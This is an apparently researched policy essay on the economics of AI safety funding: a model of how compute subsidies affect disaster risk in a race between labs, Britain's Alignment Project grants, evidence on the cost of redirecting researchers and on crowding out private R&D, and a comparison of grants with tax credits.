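Cheaper compute would also change how labs compete. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model how the risk of a disaster changes when a government lowers the price of compute for one lab or for all of them.

Each lab in the model buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between capability research, *Xp*, and safety work, *Xs*. The power of its model is

p = B × Xp^β

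and its safety is

s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ.

*s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a lab with odds of 9 to 1 has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly each responds to more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a more powerful model is to make safe.

A lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total power of all the labs' models. The winner collects a fixed prize, but only if there is no disaster. Each lab chooses the amounts that maximise its expected winnings minus its compute bill and its expected loss from a disaster. The researchers used a computer to search for an equilibrium, in which no lab could do better by changing only its own plans.

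When the labs are identical, cheaper compute for all of them raises the risk if θ is greater than α/β and reduces it if θ is smaller. Labs spend their savings on both kinds of work, and the result depends on whether the extra safety work keeps up with the extra power. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The paper cites experiments in which safety scores improved with compute, but those involved much weaker models.

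### A worked example

Take two labs, and suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles a model's power. Quadrupling the compute for safety work doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but doubling the model's power divides those odds by four. (In the formulas, α and β are ½, θ is 2, A is 10 and B is 1. The prize and the price of compute are both 1, and a disaster costs a lab nothing beyond the prize.)

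If both labs understand the risk, the chance of a disaster is 6.5 percent. A 35 percent price cut for both, the size of the credit OpenAI asked for, raises it to 7.3 percent.

Suppose one lab is more careful than its rival because it judges the risk of disaster correctly, while the rival underestimates it. The table shows what happens when the government halves the price of compute for the careful lab alone.

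| | Careful lab's chance of winning | Risk if careful lab wins | Risk if rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival thinks the odds are twice as good as they are** | | | | |
| No subsidy | 49% | 6.6% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Half price for the careful lab | 56% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| **Rival thinks the odds are 100 times as good as they are** | | | | |
| No subsidy | 46% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 18.0% |
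| Half price for the careful lab | 53% | 7.5% | 28.6% | 17.4% |

The subsidy makes both labs less safe. The careful lab uses its cheap compute to do about 2.5 times as much safety work and 1.8 times as much capability research, but the added danger from its more powerful model outweighs the extra safety work. The rival, now less likely to win, expects to gain less from being safe and cuts its safety work slightly.

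The subsidy also makes the careful lab more likely to win, which lowers the overall risk if the rival would be about four times as likely to cause a disaster. If the rival is nearly as safe, the benefit is too small and the overall risk rises. In this example, the gap between the labs has to be very large for the subsidy to reduce risk. Even when the rival thinks the odds are ten times as good as they are, the subsidy raises the risk slightly, from 10.9 to 11.1 percent.

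A government would therefore have to know how careful each lab is, and labs have an incentive to exaggerate. The reason a lab is careful matters too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager also consider a lab that is careful because it would lose more in a disaster. Subsidising that lab is often worse than subsidising its more reckless rival, because the reckless lab cuts corners when it is behind and takes fewer risks when it is ahead.

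### Assumptions behind the result

The finding that it is worth subsidising a much more careful lab depends on only the winner being able to cause a disaster. The researchers found that this result no longer holds reliably if every lab can cause one, because a reckless lab is then dangerous even when it loses. The second case seems closer to the real industry, in which several labs release powerful models within weeks of one another.

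The prize is also fixed, so a lab with a secure lead has no reason to make its model more powerful. This is why the paper also finds that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other labs can no longer compete, and the leader can spend its cheap compute on safety. A real lab would still want a better model to sell more, and the researchers accept that the result would then not strictly hold. Few governments would want to create a monopoly on that basis.

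The model also has a single round, whereas labs can change their plans every few months. The researchers checked their general claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. The worked example uses only one such combination, with θ at 2. With θ at 1, a price cut for both labs would leave the risk unchanged, and below 1 it would reduce the risk.

### Requiring safety work in return for cheap compute

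In the model, labs can spend their savings on anything. But a government can tell a lab how to use subsidised compute, and the researchers suggest studying contracts that give a lab a discount in return for a commitment to safety.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the rival thinks the odds are twice as good as they are, and such a contract gives the careful lab half-price compute only if it spends 40 percent of all its compute on safety work. Without the condition, it would choose about 20 percent. With the condition, its own risk falls to 4.2 percent and the overall risk falls to 6.4 percent, which is lower than with no subsidy. If the prize is worth $100 million, the lab expects to make about $35 million without the subsidy, $42 million with an unconditional one and $40 million with the conditional one, so it would accept the condition.

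A lab could undo all of this by relabelling capability research as safety work. If half of the 40 percent was capability research, the lab would be doing about as much safety work as it would have chosen without the condition, and the overall risk would return to about 8 percent. How well the condition works therefore depends on how well inspectors judge what counts as safety work. A lab could also meet a 40 percent rule at the subsidised site and do less safety work elsewhere, so the rule would have to cover all of its compute.

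A government could avoid that problem by keeping some of the compute for itself. When the Energy Department sought developers for the Idaho site, it said applicants could offer computing resources as part of the deal, according to the legal news site Mondaq. If it asked for 3 percent of the Paducah campus, it would get 54 megawatts of capacity, which would cost about $3 billion to build. Officials could give that capacity to universities and independent evaluators for safety research. The developer could not relabel it, because the developer would not decide how researchers used it.

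## Britain's public grants for alignment research

Britain pays researchers outside the AI labs directly through the Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The government therefore does not have to rely on a lab's description of its own work. Most of the money is meant for universities and nonprofits, so the fund can add to safety research but puts no obligation on frontier labs.

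### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund on July 30, 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. The first backers included Anthropic, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and several charities. The launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

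OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. An institute researcher helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal, but a separate panel judged the revised proposals. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000.

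One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system meant to judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour and are applying the same theory to AI systems. A third funds Stanford researchers testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They hope it will make training easier to predict and steer, but they will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Grants therefore do not avoid the overlap between safety and capability research, but here experts could consider it before any money was spent.

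Projects normally last six months to two years, so few can have finished by December 2026, and AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation. AISI had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but later wrote on the fund's website that a similar programme was "unlikely" that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). A mathematician considering a move into alignment would reasonably hesitate to rely on a fund that had run only once.

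### Links with frontier labs

Companies can apply, but they may be offered investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. A business may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over three years, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

The labs give money to the fund, and the grant agreements bind only the grant recipients. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution does not influence which projects are chosen. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A lab could favour work it expected to find useful, though there is no sign that one has.

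Separately from the grants, Britain signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 that covers alignment research and the use of AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These agreements seem more likely than the grants to affect what happens inside a lab.

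The US National Science Foundation runs its grants in much the same way. In 2023 it opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, worth up to $20 million, and Open Philanthropy, a large private funder, shared the cost. The first awards came to $10.9 million. Researchers had to show how they would establish that a whole system was safe, a narrower and more demanding brief than the British one. The money went to universities, and as with the British grants, the companies that train the largest models did not have to do anything.

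### The cost of moving a researcher

A new grant programme can pay people who already work on alignment or persuade others to take it up. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured the cost of persuading medical researchers to change topics, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites proposals.

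Myers studied which scientists entered these competitions, using data on 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a competition. Scientists entered in about one of every 1,800 pairs. For each pair, Myers scored how far the scientist would have to move from their earlier research, using software that compared their papers with the text of the invitation and gave extra weight to rare topics they had in common. Myers then used the entry decisions to estimate how much more money it takes to make up for a longer move.

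Getting scientists to move one standard deviation further from their past work, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, required four times as much expected funding (the money on offer multiplied by the chance of winning it). That was an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In Myers's example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys would find it about equally attractive to test a dengue vaccine on monkeys next, or to work on a vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV with four times the funding.

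*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change research direction by 30 percent, a shift common in the data. That is more than the NIH pays through any of its usual grants. At that price, £100 million would move about 33 scientists, though it would also pay for their research.

Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who faced tighter budgets in their part of the NIH. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. The targeted grants also tended to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

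These figures probably overstate the cost of moving a researcher into alignment. A biologist may need new equipment costing more than $100,000, whereas a theorist needs little more than time and a computer. The Alignment Project also asks people to apply methods they already know to a new problem. The economists at Yale and MIT, for example, still do economic theory.

The British rules are also less helpful on training, which the grants do not cover because AISI expects teams to have the skills they need already. Myers points out that almost no public funder pays scientists simply to change direction. A grant that gave a good mathematician a year to learn the field might do more than another experiment by an established team, but the mathematician would have no results to show at the first milestone.

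### Public money and private research

Public research money could replace private spending if companies use it for work they would have paid for anyway, or increase private spending if it makes further research more worthwhile.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defence spending to test whether public research funding adds to companies' own research spending or replaces it. Military research budgets rise and fall with wars and threats, which have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects, so the economists used the changes in public funding that each industry could expect from its usual share of defence research. In data from OECD countries and French companies, a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 4.3 percent. Companies also employed more researchers, so the increase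 was not just higher pay.

This is a large effect in cash terms. If the government funds £10 million of an industry's research and companies fund £90 million, another £1 million of public money would bring in about £3.9 million of private money. But the estimate cannot apply to frontier AI, where public funding is tiny. It would imply that adding £2.7 million to the Alignment Project could lead labs to raise their research spending by 4.3 percent, or hundreds of millions of pounds. The public money in the study also went to the companies themselves, often through contracts for weapons and aircraft, which gave them work they could build on afterwards.

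Other studies are less encouraging. Lach (2002), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, found that each shekel of Israeli government grants led small companies to spend 11 more of their own on research. Large companies appeared to spend less, though the fall was not statistically significant. They received most of the grant money, so the average effect was close to zero. But Wallsten (2000) found that US grants to small technology companies replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar.

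The closest parallel to the Alignment Project is public money for research outside companies. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) found that an extra $10 million of NIH grants led to two to three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, which evidently used the science. Unlike a drug company, which can sell what it builds on public research, an AI lab that reads a paper on detecting deception may have nothing new to sell.

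### Whether labs would spend less themselves

Outside grants could give labs an excuse to do less. A lab might leave a problem to universities, wait for the papers and use the results for free. It could also point to a donation as proof of its commitment. Sceptics already doubt how seriously the backers take the fund. DIGIT, a Scottish technology site, called the fund's £27 million "a rounding error" next to spending on AI development. OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 80 minutes of the computing it has committed to buy in 2026.

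OpenAI presents the grant as an addition to its own safety research, though it would do so whether or not that were true. Its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the grant "complements our internal alignment work", according to Computer Weekly.

The kind of work the grants support gives a better reason to think they won't lead labs to cut their own spending. OpenAI says that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds. If a lab was never going to pay for a project in economic theory or cryptography, a public grant for that project cannot lead the lab to spend less on it. The risk is higher for work that both labs and public grants fund, such as building tests for dangerous behaviour.

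The grants are also too small to do much harm. Even if labs cut a pound of their own safety work for every pound of grants, the whole £27 million would displace only about nine days of Anthropic's spending on safety computing, which is roughly estimated at $1.4 billion a year. A fund of £1 billion a year would carry a much larger risk.

There is no direct evidence on whether public grants lead labs to cut their own safety work, because labs do not publish safety spending on a consistent basis from year to year. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate dates from July 2026, after the grants had begun, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. In 2023 and 2024, before the fund existed, OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received less computing than it had been promised, which suggests that labs can neglect safety work even without public grants.

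A government could require labs to report their own spending regularly as a condition of joining the fund as partners. The reports would at least show whether a lab's spending fell after it joined. But a lab that disliked the condition could withhold its donation, so AISI might have to choose between the information and the money.

### A grant and a tax credit of £100 million

If the British government had £100 million to spend on safety research, it could award grants on the Alignment Project's terms or offer labs a 25 percent tax credit on all their safety spending.

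| | Grants | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects | An expert panel | The lab |
| Who owns the results | The recipient, but the fund gets a free worldwide licence | The lab |
| What officials can check | The plan before the work starts, then progress and a final report | Costs, and perhaps a sample of projects, after the work is done |
| Added safety research | Up to £100 million | £44 million if the elasticity is 0.5, £80 million if it is 1 |
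| Access to a lab's strongest models | Only if the lab agrees | Parliament could make it a condition |

If a fifth of the projects would have gone ahead without the money, the grants add only £80 million, the same as the credit does with an elasticity of 1. AISI tries to prevent this in its smaller Challenge Fund by asking for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants will say their research qualifies, but that is easier to believe from a university team with no other source of money than from a lab with billions in the bank.

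Officials also keep more control over a grant than over a credit. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones. It can stop paying or ask for some of the money back if a project fails without a good reason.

The grant's licence lets the fund and its partners use a new safety method without paying for it, but the method may not be published, because AISI settles publication rules case by case. Under a tax credit, the lab could keep its results secret unless the law required it to share them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for its own credit. Grants can also go to very small teams, including independent researchers whom AISI matches with a host organisation, and a tax credit would not help them.

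The tax credit's main advantage is that it reaches the people who work with unreleased models every day. A university team with Amazon credits can run open models and pay to send questions to released commercial ones. It usually cannot look inside a lab's newest model or study a version without safety training, and it cannot force the lab to give it access. This rules out some of the most useful experiments, such as checking whether a method for detecting deception still works on the most capable system. The £5 million of cloud credits would also not pay for many large experiments, since Anthropic spent about that much on computing for research and training every 14 hours in 2025.

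Parliament could limit the credit to labs that let approved researchers study their strongest models. But £100 million is less than a day of Anthropic's revenue, and a lab worried about leaks might give up the credit. Even if a lab accepted, the credit would not pay the outside researchers. The government could instead offer labs something they value more in return for access, such as a site for a data centre, and use grants to pay the researchers. If a grant went to a US lab rather than a university, the lab could lose part of its research credit on the project.
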